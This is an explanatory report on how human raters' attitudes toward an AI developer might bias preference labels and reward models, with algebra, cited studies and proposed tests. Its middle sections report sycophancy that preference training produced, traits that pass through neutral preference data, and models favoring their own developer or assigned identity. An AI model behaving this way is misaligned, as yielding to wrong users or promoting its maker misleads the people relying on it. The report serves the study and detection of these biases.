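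In practice, developers often mix these roles. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to follow company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Miceli and Posada collected one set of instructions that included the line "We value your individual opinion" and, a few lines later, a warning that people who gave low-quality responses would be banned. A worker who needs the money will probably take the threat of a ban more seriously than the assurance that their opinion is valued.

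Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, so that a developer could insist on its own standards for tone while leaving raters free to disagree about facts or offense. He also warns against presenting labels as the independent judgment of experts or the public when the developer's preferences largely determined them. Doing so would make the raters seem partly responsible for the model's behavior, even though the developer had kept most of the control.

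## How a shared attitude gets from labels into a trained model

An attitude toward the developer can affect the trained model only through the choices that raters record. Simple algebra shows which comparisons transmit the attitude to the model and which don't transmit it at all.

### When the attitude cancels out

Suppose rater i privately gives response y to prompt x a score of

r(x, y) + a_i · h(y)

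Here r(x, y) is how good the response seems apart from any feelings about the developer. The attitude a_i is positive if the rater likes the developer and negative if the rater dislikes it, and h(y) is the strength of the developer cue in the response. When the rater compares y with another response y′, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + a_i · (h(y) − h(y′))

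If both responses carry equally strong cues, the last term is zero and even a strong attitude has no effect. The table shows the results for three pairs of equally good responses and a rater whose attitude toward Norvane is 0.4.

| Pair | Cue in first response | Cue in second response | What remains of the attitude | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts from Norvane's model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
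| Norvane's model against a rival's | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Praise of Norvane against criticism of it | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 69% |

A developer that compares only drafts from its own model is therefore fairly safe from this bias. The bias grows if one draft is more recognizable than the other, but a small difference has little effect. With cues of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, raters would choose the first draft 52 percent of the time.

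In the formula, an attitude adds a fixed amount to a response's score. Resentment that makes raters careless instead adds noise to the labels, even when the cues are equal.

When raters compare a response from Norvane's model with one from a rival's, their attitude toward Norvane has its full effect on the choice. More precisely, the effect depends on how much more they like Norvane than the rival, so a rater who admires both companies equally will choose as neutrally as one who has heard of neither.

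Raters' attitudes toward a company can shape the reward model more directly when the answers praise or criticize that company. Suppose a user asks whether Norvane handles private data responsibly, and Norvane's model drafts one answer that defends the company and another that lists its failings. Hiding who wrote the drafts doesn't remove this influence, since both name Norvane. If raters choose the defense out of goodwill, the reward model learns to score praise of Norvane highly, without bullet points or another stylistic habit serving as a proxy for the company. However, few prompts are about the developer, and an admirer who values candor might prefer the critical answer.

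When raters score one response at a time, there is no second response to cancel out their attitude toward the developer. On a seven-point scale, goodwill might add half a point to every response that carries the cue. That would be harmless if all the responses came from one model and all raters saw similar prompts, because adding a constant doesn't change which response scores higher. It does harm when the developer also uses ratings of other models, or when admirers and critics rate different topics, as in the earlier example of programming and cooking questions.

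Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of the cancellation result. They study when biased labels lead a reward model to favor sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can create that preference.

In mixed pairs, a company's average reward model score depends on how lopsided its wins and losses are as well as how many it has. Suppose goodwill lets nine out of ten Norvane responses beat a typical rival response 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Norvane then wins 54 percent of all choices. But to fit these results, the reward model has to score each of the nine responses about 0.4 above the rival's and the tenth about 4.6 below, which puts Norvane's average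 about 0.1 lower than the rival's. Loyal raters who reject a company's worst answers may therefore distort the reward model less than the company's overall win rate suggests.

### How a small lean in the labels grows

Usually only some raters will share an attitude. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative numbers to calculate the effect of a bias in part of the labels. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that stressed raters come to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Their arithmetic applies to any influence that pushes labels in one direction, including raters' opinions of the developer.

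If p₀ is the share of choices a response would win without the bias, f is the fraction of labels affected and δ is the shift in those labels, the overall share becomes

p = p₀ + f · δ

Suppose two responses are equally good, but for 30 percent of the labels, the chance of preferring one of them is 10 percentage points higher. Its expected share of the labels rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53. To match that share, the reward model must learn a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, instead of zero.

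The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If training reached the ideal balance between the two, the probability of each response would be proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. An extra score gap of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of the favored response over the other by exp(0.12/λ). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3-fold. If the model would otherwise have given the two responses equally often, it now gives the favored one 77 percent of the time, even though raters chose it only 53 percent of the time.

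The penalty strength of 0.1 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At a strength of 1, the favored response would appear 53 percent of the time, exactly as in the labels. The penalty strength is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because halving both the scores and the penalty strength leaves the trained model unchanged.

Training magnifies real differences in quality in the same way. A response that unbiased raters prefer 73 percent of the time leads by one point, and with a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies its odds about 22,000-fold. A bias of 0.12 points is too small to reverse that lead. It matters mainly when two responses are nearly tied, as may often happen when a question has no single right answer.

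The effect also depends on how common a behavior was before this training. If the odds of praising Norvane rise 3.3-fold, a model that praised it in half of the relevant answers will praise it in 77 percent, while a model that praised it in 2 percent will praise it in only about 6 percent. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never does what the reward model favors.

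They also tested whether a gap in scores predicts a model's behavior. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the kept one agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

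That is good evidence for the last step, from a biased reward model to biased behavior. It is much weaker evidence for the first step, because Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the attitudes of the people whose labels trained those reward models. Developers also train models in several rounds, often with different raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that later rounds might dilute or override a bias from an earlier one.

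### When raters disagree about the developer

Opposing attitudes offset one another. If 30 percent of labels shift 10 points toward Norvane and another 30 percent shift 10 points away from it, two equally good responses still split 50–50. If only 20 percent shift away, a 1-point lean toward Norvane remains, which produces a score gap of 0.04. At a penalty strength of 0.1, that gap raises the odds about 1.5-fold, compared with 3.3-fold if no labels shift away.

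When two responses differ in quality and raters' opposing attitudes are perfectly balanced, the reward model learns which response is better but underestimates by how much. Suppose Norvane's response is better by 1, so that a neutral rater picks it 73 percent of the time. Raters with an attitude of +1 pick it 88 percent of the time, and raters with an attitude of −1 pick it 50 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the group picks it 69 percent of the time.

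The balance also has to hold for each kind of prompt. If Norvane's admirers label most of the programming prompts and its critics label most of the medical ones, the overall average may look neutral, but the reward model could still learn to favor Norvane's style in answers about code and penalize it in answers about health.

That kind of sorting is plausible because raters work in groups. People on one project may have the same managers, pay rate and online forum, and a rumor about the client or a sudden pay cut can reach all of them in the same week. Their labels may then resemble one another more than the labels of people picked at random would. Statisticians call the resulting loss of information the design effect. For groups of equal size n it is

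D = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ

where ρ measures how similar the labels within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than labels from different groups) to 1 (identical). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and 1,000 divided by 20.9 is about 48. The 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

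With 1,000 independent labels, the margin of error for a 50 percent share is about 3 percentage points. With 48, it is about 14 points, so the developer couldn't detect a 3-point lean. Adding people to the same groups hardly helps. Ten thousand raters in five groups of 2,000 provide about as much information as 50 independent raters, whereas 1,000 raters in 100 groups of 10 provide about as much as 526. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who produce preference labels, so the true loss of precision could be much smaller or larger.

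The design effect describes how precise an estimate is and doesn't change the average lean. If some groups like Norvane and others dislike it, the correlation within groups rises, but the average may still be about right. If every group likes Norvane equally, the groups don't differ, so the correlation could be zero even though the labels as a whole lean toward Norvane.

More labels can't remove a lean that all groups share, and they make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. In the earlier example, the share should have been 50 percent. With 1,000 independent labels, the developer would estimate it at 53 percent, give or take 3 points, and with 100,000 the estimate would still be 53 percent, give or take 0.3 points.

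Testing the reward model on new labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that those labels contain the same bias, so a reward model that has learned it will predict them well.

### What the reward model does with unrecorded attitudes

Developers could correct for an attitude if they knew which labels it had affected, but they rarely record raters' attitudes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when such context is hidden, standard reward modeling ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule used in some elections. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against all other possible responses. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

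A count of wins measures how often people prefer something but not how much it matters to them. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose reading about the grants takes 1 point of value from 80 percent of students and gives 20 points to the other 20 percent. The average student gains 3.2 points, but the grant information wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

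Attitudes toward a developer could have a similar result. If 60 percent of raters like Norvane slightly, 40 percent detest it, and they all follow their feelings whenever two responses are equally good, Norvane wins 60 percent of those comparisons. The labels don't show how strongly the minority felt. In practice, raters don't always follow their feelings, and those with strong feelings will do so more consistently than those with weak ones, but each rater still contributes only one choice per comparison.

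Hidden context can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches the average of people's true scores if the hidden influence is random noise that is independent and similar for every response. A rater's passing moods might meet this condition. Attitudes toward a developer don't meet it when responses carry different cues, because they systematically raise or lower the scores of only the responses that point to that developer.

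No method can recover the average scores in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, one team of raters might like bullet points and have never heard of Norvane, while another has no opinion on bullet points but likes Norvane, whose model uses them. The two teams could produce exactly the same labels. To tell them apart, the developer would have to record something else, such as which model wrote each response or what the raters think of the company.

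Borda count also gives people a reason to vote strategically. Suppose a rater wants Norvane's response to rank first of three, and thinks response B is its main competitor and response C is the worst. Ranking B below C lowers B's count, which improves the chances of Norvane's response. A rater with a grudge against Norvane could likewise rank its response below one they think is worse. There seems to be no evidence that raters do this, and one person among thousands would change little.

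Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tried it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness labels, 77 percent with only the harmlessness labels, and 53 percent with both. The drop for the combined data showed that something was missing from the record. The same method might reveal that raters are divided over a developer, but not that they all favor it, because goodwill shared by every rater doesn't spread the scores out.

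### Whether attitudes can pass through neutral text

The argument so far depends on cues that a rater can recognize. Recent experiments show that preference data can also change a model in ways that nobody could guess from reading the pairs. Most of these experiments used labels from AI models or fixed rules, so they don't show that raters' attitudes affect models this way.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. The researchers asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly and then objected, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before preference training with DPO and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

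The preference data contained almost nothing that would teach this. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one turn of conversation. In 11 examples a user corrected a fact, and the model's replies were reasonable. Blank and colleagues also had an AI judge look for agreement with the user's opinions more generally. It found such agreement slightly less often in the preferred responses (5.9 percent) than in the rejected ones (6.4 percent).

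The cause was which model had written each response. The developers had labeled about half of the pairs with a rule that always marks the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to a user's objection. OLMo 3 gave in 35 percent of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it only on these pairs, and 0.6 percent of the time when they reversed the labels.

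A rater so loyal to one model that they always chose its responses would produce the same labels as that rule. If raters consistently favored Norvane's responses over those of one rival, the trained model might therefore pick up other habits of Norvane's model, even ones that don't appear in any of the pairs. But those habits would come from the model that wrote the responses, and the experiment doesn't suggest that the trained model would also take on the raters' opinion of Norvane.

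Real loyalty would also be much weaker than the rule, and Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full increase. The other half of the data, in which GPT-4.1 had chosen between responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of that increase. But the effect was hard to remove. Deleting the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce it.

Choosing which pairs to include can have a similar effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with ordinary preference data and a short instruction describing a trait. The method scores each pair by how much the instruction would increase a model's tendency to favor the preferred response over the rejected one. Training another model on the highest-scoring pairs strengthens the trait in that model, even if the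 two models are of different kinds.

Raters with a shared attitude also influence which responses are marked as preferred, but far less precisely than an algorithm that searches for the most useful pairs. Even the algorithm doesn't always succeed. When Blank and colleagues used it to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic of OLMo 3's rule-labeled pairs, models trained on those pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection. It worked better on an older dataset, Tulu 2.5.

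The closest test with human labels, an informal experiment, gave a mostly negative result. It trained copies of a very small language model on PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations on neutral topics. The American and British copies differed slightly in formatting, such as how often they used colons. But none of the four copies was reliably closer to its own raters' country on unrelated survey questions about politics and society. With about 600 pairs per country, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect. Nationality is also only a rough proxy for an attitude, and the experiment did not use the raters' opinions of AI companies.

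### Brands that preference training never mentioned

Brand recommendations are closer to the subject because they involve attitudes toward companies. For *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Tapan Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models usually named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but usually chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. In 26 of the 42 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand that models named first.

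To find out where this comes from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. He gave each version a short list of brands and measured the probability that it would pick the usual recommendation over the famous name. Training on sample answers changed this probability little, but DPO raised it by 11 percentage points in Tulu 3 8B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 24 in OLMo 3 7B.

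Yet the data for this stage contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's pairs for requests for a recommendation in the 26 categories. In three cases, the preferred answer led with the brand that models later came to pick, and in one case the rejected answer did. The change wasn't limited to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent before any of this training, 27 percent after it had learned from sample answers, and 67 percent after DPO.

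The 24-point figure for OLMo 3 7B needs some caution because it comes from the model's internal probabilities. When Parikh had the model write out its picks from lists of its own, the recommended brand's share rose only from 34 to 36 percent after DPO, then to 42 percent after a later stage of training. In the other two models, the written picks and the probabilities mostly agreed.

AI models or fixed rules supplied the labels that Parikh describes, so human raters' opinions of Nike or Brooks cannot directly explain these results. He suspects that the AI judges passed on their own brand preferences. GPT-4o had rated the responses for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3's picks about 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90 percent interval, 2 to 14). A similar comparison for the OLMo models, with Qwen3-32B in place of the judge, found no clear movement. If AI judges can pass on brand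 preferences through pairs about other subjects, human raters might too, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Why a model might favor its own developer

In Parikh's study, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models. There are several possible explanations for this gap, and some fit the evidence better than the idea that raters favor the company they work for.

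A model may favor a product because it identifies with that product. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to match each with one of two AI names. On its public website, GPT-4o matched the pleasant words with "GPT" and the unpleasant ones with the rival in at least 90 percent of cases. Through OpenAI's API, where the model doesn't automatically receive a message saying it is ChatGPT, the figure was 51 to 53 percent, about the rate expected by chance.

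The researchers then added one line identifying GPT-4o. When the line named ChatGPT, the preference for "GPT" returned. When it falsely named Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favored that name instead in more than 99 percent of cases. GPT-4o also favored OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of cases when the line named ChatGPT, but in 10 percent when it named Gemini.

GPT-4o's preference followed whichever identity the model had at the time, and it extended even to a fictional model called Kingo and the invented company behind it. If raters' goodwill toward OpenAI had become a fixed part of GPT-4o, the preference should have survived a change of name. These results came from word matching, which is different from giving advice, but in most of the tests with job candidates and software proposals, the models also favored the option linked to their assigned identity.

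Parikh's other results also fit this explanation. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Goodwill toward a company should increase recommendations of all its products, whereas identification with an assistant might increase recommendations of only that assistant.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias also differs between developers. The researchers asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers warn against using their tests to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

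Deliberate training is a simpler explanation than raters' attitudes for at least part of this pattern. Betley and colleagues note that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave, covers how Claude should relate to the company. For raters' attitudes to explain the pattern, Anthropic's raters would have to like Anthropic, OpenAI's be neutral about OpenAI, and Google's be slightly hostile to Google. That is possible, but the three companies have hired through some of the same contracting firms, which usually conceal the client's name.

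AI judges could carry a human bias to models that no human rater ever judged. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a model that has learned a bias from its raters can pass it on when it judges responses for another model. GPT-4o learned partly from human feedback and later rated the responses for Tulu 3. Some of what it passed on might have started with people, but no one could tell from Tulu 3's labels alone whether it came from the raters' attitudes, OpenAI's instructions to them or the text GPT-4o was trained on before any rater saw its answers.

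## How to test preference data for this bias

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2023 that the bias he was most nervous about was that of "the human feedback raters" (quoted in Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*). But the usual checks on preference data look for careless raters, so they can miss a rater who reads every response closely but favors one company.

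### Why routine checks miss a shared attitude

The most common check is whether raters agree. According to Eckman and colleagues, large labeling projects typically collect about three labels per item so that they can measure agreement. This is a good way to find people who click at random, but agreement also rises when raters lean the same way. If two raters each choose Norvane's response with probability p, the chance that they agree is

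p² + (1 − p)²

When two responses are equally good, two unbiased raters agree half the time. If goodwill leads each rater to choose Norvane's response 60 percent of the time, they agree 52 percent of the time. If each chooses it 80 percent of the time, they agree 68 percent of the time.

Agreement scores can lead a contracting firm to remove its only neutral rater. Suppose four raters choose Norvane's response 80 percent of the time and a fifth favors neither developer. The fifth agrees with each colleague 50 percent of the time, while the other four average about 64 percent.

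Developers can also show raters the same pair twice, some time apart, but an attitude that lasts for months will look like reliability on this test. A rater who guesses will repeat the earlier choice about half the time, while a rater who always picks Norvane's response will repeat it every time.

### What consistency checks can find

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether a label reflects a real preference:

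- Temporal consistency: does a rater judge the same item in the same way on another occasion?
- Framing consistency: does the judgment stay the same if the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Order consistency: does a rater still choose the same response when the two swap places?
- Cross-item consistency: does a rater take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

One study used PRISM to test whether people rate responses consistently over time. In 44 cases, someone had scored exactly the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, such as when scores for a stock greeting varied widely, and had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14. One participant gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps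 because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

The researchers used PluriHarms to test framing consistency. One participant gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

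The 13-point gap in harm ratings and the 18.6 percent of flipped verdicts come from a further analysis of PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in a random selection of that person's ratings.

Both figures may overstate the effect of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13.2-point gap between the more and less consistent halves of participants as a shift in mean ratings from filtering. But if both halves supplied equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five people. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for panels from the consistent half and 11 for panels from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 percent figure may combine both counts, in which case filtering alone would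 flip fewer prompts.

Consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret the question differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each can pass every check by applying their own meaning consistently, although their labels measure different things. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "sounds like the company I trust" can also pass this way.

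The checks are still worth running because they help separate noise from stable leanings, and the simplest version is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. To detect attitudes toward a developer, though, researchers have to vary or measure something connected with the developer.

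### Telling some raters who the client is

The clearest way to measure the effect of sponsor awareness is to create it at random, as researchers did in the survey experiments. A developer could do this in five steps:

1. Prepare pairs that each contain one response from its own model and one from a rival's, in random order and without names.
2. Tell a randomly chosen half of the raters who commissioned the project, and give the other half only a code name.
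3. Give both groups the same pairs, instructions and pay.
4. Compare how often each group chooses the developer's response.
5. Ask everyone afterwards who they thought the client was.

The number of raters depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. If the two groups choose the developer's response with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

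independent labels. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a change from 50 to 53 percent, the formula gives about 4,400 labels per group.

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, so the developer also has to allow for the design effect. If each rater supplies 50 labels and the correlation between them is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 15,000 labels, or 300 raters. The 0.05 is a guess, and at 0.10 each group would need more than 500 raters.

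Asking each rater for more labels helps only a little. With 200 labels each instead of 50, the study would still need about 240 raters per group, and no amount of extra labeling could reduce that below about 220. Smaller effects require many more raters, about 2,700 per group for a 1-point effect at 50 labels each.

If a third of the raters in the code-name group learned the client's name from colleagues, a 3-point difference between the groups would shrink to 2 points, and the developer would need more than twice as many raters to detect it. Assigning whole teams to one condition would limit raters telling each other the name, but the precision of the result would then depend more on the number of teams than on the number of raters.

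The average could also hide opposite effects, as it did for the gun owners' coalition. Suppose the client's name moves admirers 3 points toward the company and critics 3 points away. If the developer had measured attitudes beforehand and half the raters were admirers, the same 300 raters per group would be enough to detect the 6-point difference between the two reactions.

A result close to zero is informative only if the study could have detected an effect that matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) shows how to check this. A chatbot moved people's support for a policy by about 13 points whether or not a label identified it as AI. The estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, and an equivalence test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points. Since 97.8 percent of those who saw the label remembered it, inattention can't explain the result. With 300 raters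 per group, the developer could rule out effects larger than about 1.8 points if the estimated difference were zero.

This experiment can show that knowing the client changes labels, but not why. Raters might favor a company they like, or they might apply what they believe its standards are. The experiment also can't show how much bias existing data contains, because that depends on how many earlier raters knew or guessed the client.

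### Swapping the names on responses

To test how a response's stated source affects ratings, a developer can show raters identical pairs with correct names, no names or swapped names. Zhu and colleagues did this with "human" and "AI" labels. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) extended the design to financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. With three sources, there are two ways to mislabel every text, and the experiment used both so that the results wouldn't depend on one particular mismatch.

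Comparing results under correct and swapped names separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text. Suppose Norvane's response wins 65 percent of the time under its own name and 45 percent under the rival's name. On the scale that reward models use, these win rates correspond to score gaps of 0.62 and −0.20. Half the difference between the gaps, 0.41, is the advantage from Norvane's name. Their average, 0.21, is the advantage from its text, so Norvane's response should win about 55 percent of the time without names.

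If Norvane's response wins 60 percent of the time in the group that sees no names, raters may be recognizing its style and favoring it for that reason. A test that only swaps names could miss this.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports evidence of a similar problem among AI judges. Eight models ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. With names hidden, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 higher on the study's scale than other judges did. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by 0.094, or about 8 percent, so nearly all of it must have come from the answers themselves. But an AI judge may share the preferences of the model that wrote the answer, so the result doesn't show how well human raters recognize a style.

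The developer should also check that raters noticed the names. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect people's judgments of faulty arguments, only 67.3 percent of participants shown the label "AI with human assistance" could identify it. If a third of raters overlook or misremember a company's name, the measured effect will understate the name's influence on the rest.

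Researchers have tried this on AI judges, using real company names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, false names shifted preference votes by up to 50 percentage points but quality ratings by no more than 12. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. If people behave similarly, a developer that asks only for quality scores could miss much of the effect on raters' choices.

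The closest thing to a direct test on people is a claim by the research company Pulse Labs. In *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses*, Pulse Labs claims that people who liked OpenAI's GPT often chose answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, when they couldn't see the brands. This is a reason to run a proper experiment, but it shouldn't carry much weight because it is a company's promotional claim. Even if it is right, the fans might have chosen the same answers with the brands visible.

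Swapping developer names measures how much a visible name can affect ratings, but raters often don't see one in ordinary work. Using false names also deceives raters, so researchers should explain the experiment to them afterwards. Researchers should exclude responses that mention the model's real developer, because these would reveal the swap.

### Asking raters what they think of the developer

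Neither experiment requires knowing how raters feel about the company. Those feelings are harder to measure, because raters have good reason not to tell a contracting firm that they dislike its client.

An outside body, such as a university, could run the survey. The contracting firm would give each rater a random code and send the university the labels with the codes attached. Raters would enter the same code in the survey, and the university would publish results only for large groups. The survey should ask about several developers, since asking only about Norvane would reveal the client. On platforms that record raters' screens, raters would need to answer on a different device.

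A test can follow the timing used by Beck and colleagues, who surveyed people's attitudes to AI a week before the labeling job. But only 39 percent of the people they surveyed came back to label. The replacements, who hadn't taken the survey, labeled more like AI enthusiasts than like skeptics, so conclusions about survey respondents may not apply to a project's whole workforce.

A single question about trust won't be enough, because the difference in trust between two AI systems can depend on the kind of trust measured. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compared trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among users in China. DeepSeek's advantage was about three times as large for emotional trust (a coefficient of 0.131) as for trust based on reasoned judgment (0.041).

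In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people debated a political topic with a supposedly Chinese chatbot. Those who trusted its competence more were more persuaded, while those who trusted its honesty and care for users more were less persuaded. The researchers found this pattern after the fact and call it tentative, but a survey that averaged the two kinds of trust could have missed both relationships.

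Once researchers have the survey answers, they need to separate liking a company from liking how its model writes. Ines may like Norvane because she enjoys its chatbot's style. If she then chooses responses in that style, she is expressing a legitimate taste. Researchers can distinguish the two by randomly showing company names on some pairs and hiding them on others, and then fitting the model

log-odds of choosing Norvane's response = q + u + γ · c + β · a · c

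Here q is how much better raters in general find Norvane's response in that pair, and u is the individual rater's usual leaning toward Norvane's responses, including any taste for their style. The cue c is 1 if the names are visible and 0 if they aren't, and a is the rater's attitude toward Norvane minus the average attitude. The term γ is the effect of the names on a rater with an average attitude.

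The number of interest is β, which measures how much more the names help Norvane among raters who like it. If γ is 0 and β is 0.2, seeing the names would raise the chance of choosing an equally good Norvane response from 50 to 55 percent for a rater one point above average, and lower it to 45 percent for a rater one point below. This analysis could show that attitudes predict how raters react to a name, but not that they cause the reaction, since people who like Norvane may also differ from its critics in age, politics or experience with AI.

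Some raters won't trust even a university with their opinion of Norvane. A list experiment can estimate how many raters dislike the company without asking any of them to reveal their own view. Half of the raters see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "I dislike Norvane". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 percent of raters dislike Norvane. The harmless statements should be chosen so that few people would agree with all four or reject all four, because a rater who agrees with all five statements reveals that they dislike Norvane.

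Randomized response gives similar protection. Each rater secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a 1 whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on any other number, so any particular "yes" might be due to the die. If 40 percent say yes, the share who really dislike the company is (0.40 − 1/6) / (5/6), or 28 percent.

The evidence for these methods is mixed. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments on ways to get more honest answers. List experiments helped in 15 of 29 cases. Randomized response and related methods helped in 8 of 19, although researchers had designed eight of the other 11 to make the method fail. Some people ignored the instructions because they didn't want to look guilty of something they hadn't done.

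List experiments, which ask about opinions indirectly, produce about 14 times as much noise as direct questions. They also show how common an opinion is in a group but not who holds it, so researchers can't use the results as individual attitude scores in the model above. Researchers could still use them to check whether a confidential direct survey understates hostility.

Forgiving wording may be more useful because it produces an answer for each rater. A question might begin, "Some people who do this work like the companies that build the models, and others don't." In the review by Zaal and colleagues, this approach worked in all 18 experiments, which came from only four papers. Those experiments mostly dealt with embarrassment. A rater who fears losing work also needs to know that the contracting firm will never see the answers. Simply promising more anonymity did not help in any of the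 four experiments that tested it.

### Comparing raters of equal skill

Rater attitudes may affect only certain kinds of responses, such as refusals or medical warnings. Test designers use a method called differential item functioning to find questions that work differently for different groups. For example, if girls and boys with the same mathematical ability have different chances of solving a problem about baseball, the problem probably measures knowledge of baseball as well as mathematics. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this method for finding differences in interpretation that consistency checks miss.

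To apply it here, researchers would first measure raters' skill with pairs in which one response is clearly better and nothing hints at the developer. They would then compare admirers and critics of Norvane who scored equally well. Suppose 80 percent of skilled admirers but only 60 percent of equally skilled critics choose Norvane's cautious answer to a question about a drug. If the two groups make nearly identical choices on cooking questions, the difference has something to do with the drug answer. The researchers can then look for similar gaps in other answers with warnings.

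If the matching pairs contain developer cues, critics who mark down Norvane's good responses will look less skilled, and the comparison will hide some of the bias. The method also can't detect an attitude that affects every pair equally, because no unaffected pairs would be left for comparison.

Testing for this bias takes far more labels per item than developers usually collect. Even if 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other prefer the same response, detecting that gap takes about 80 raters from each group for a single pair, compared with the usual three labels in total. Researchers could pool similar pairs or have hundreds of raters label a small set of pairs. They should also expect false alarms, since a 5 percent significance threshold would flag about 50 of every 1,000 pairs with no real difference.

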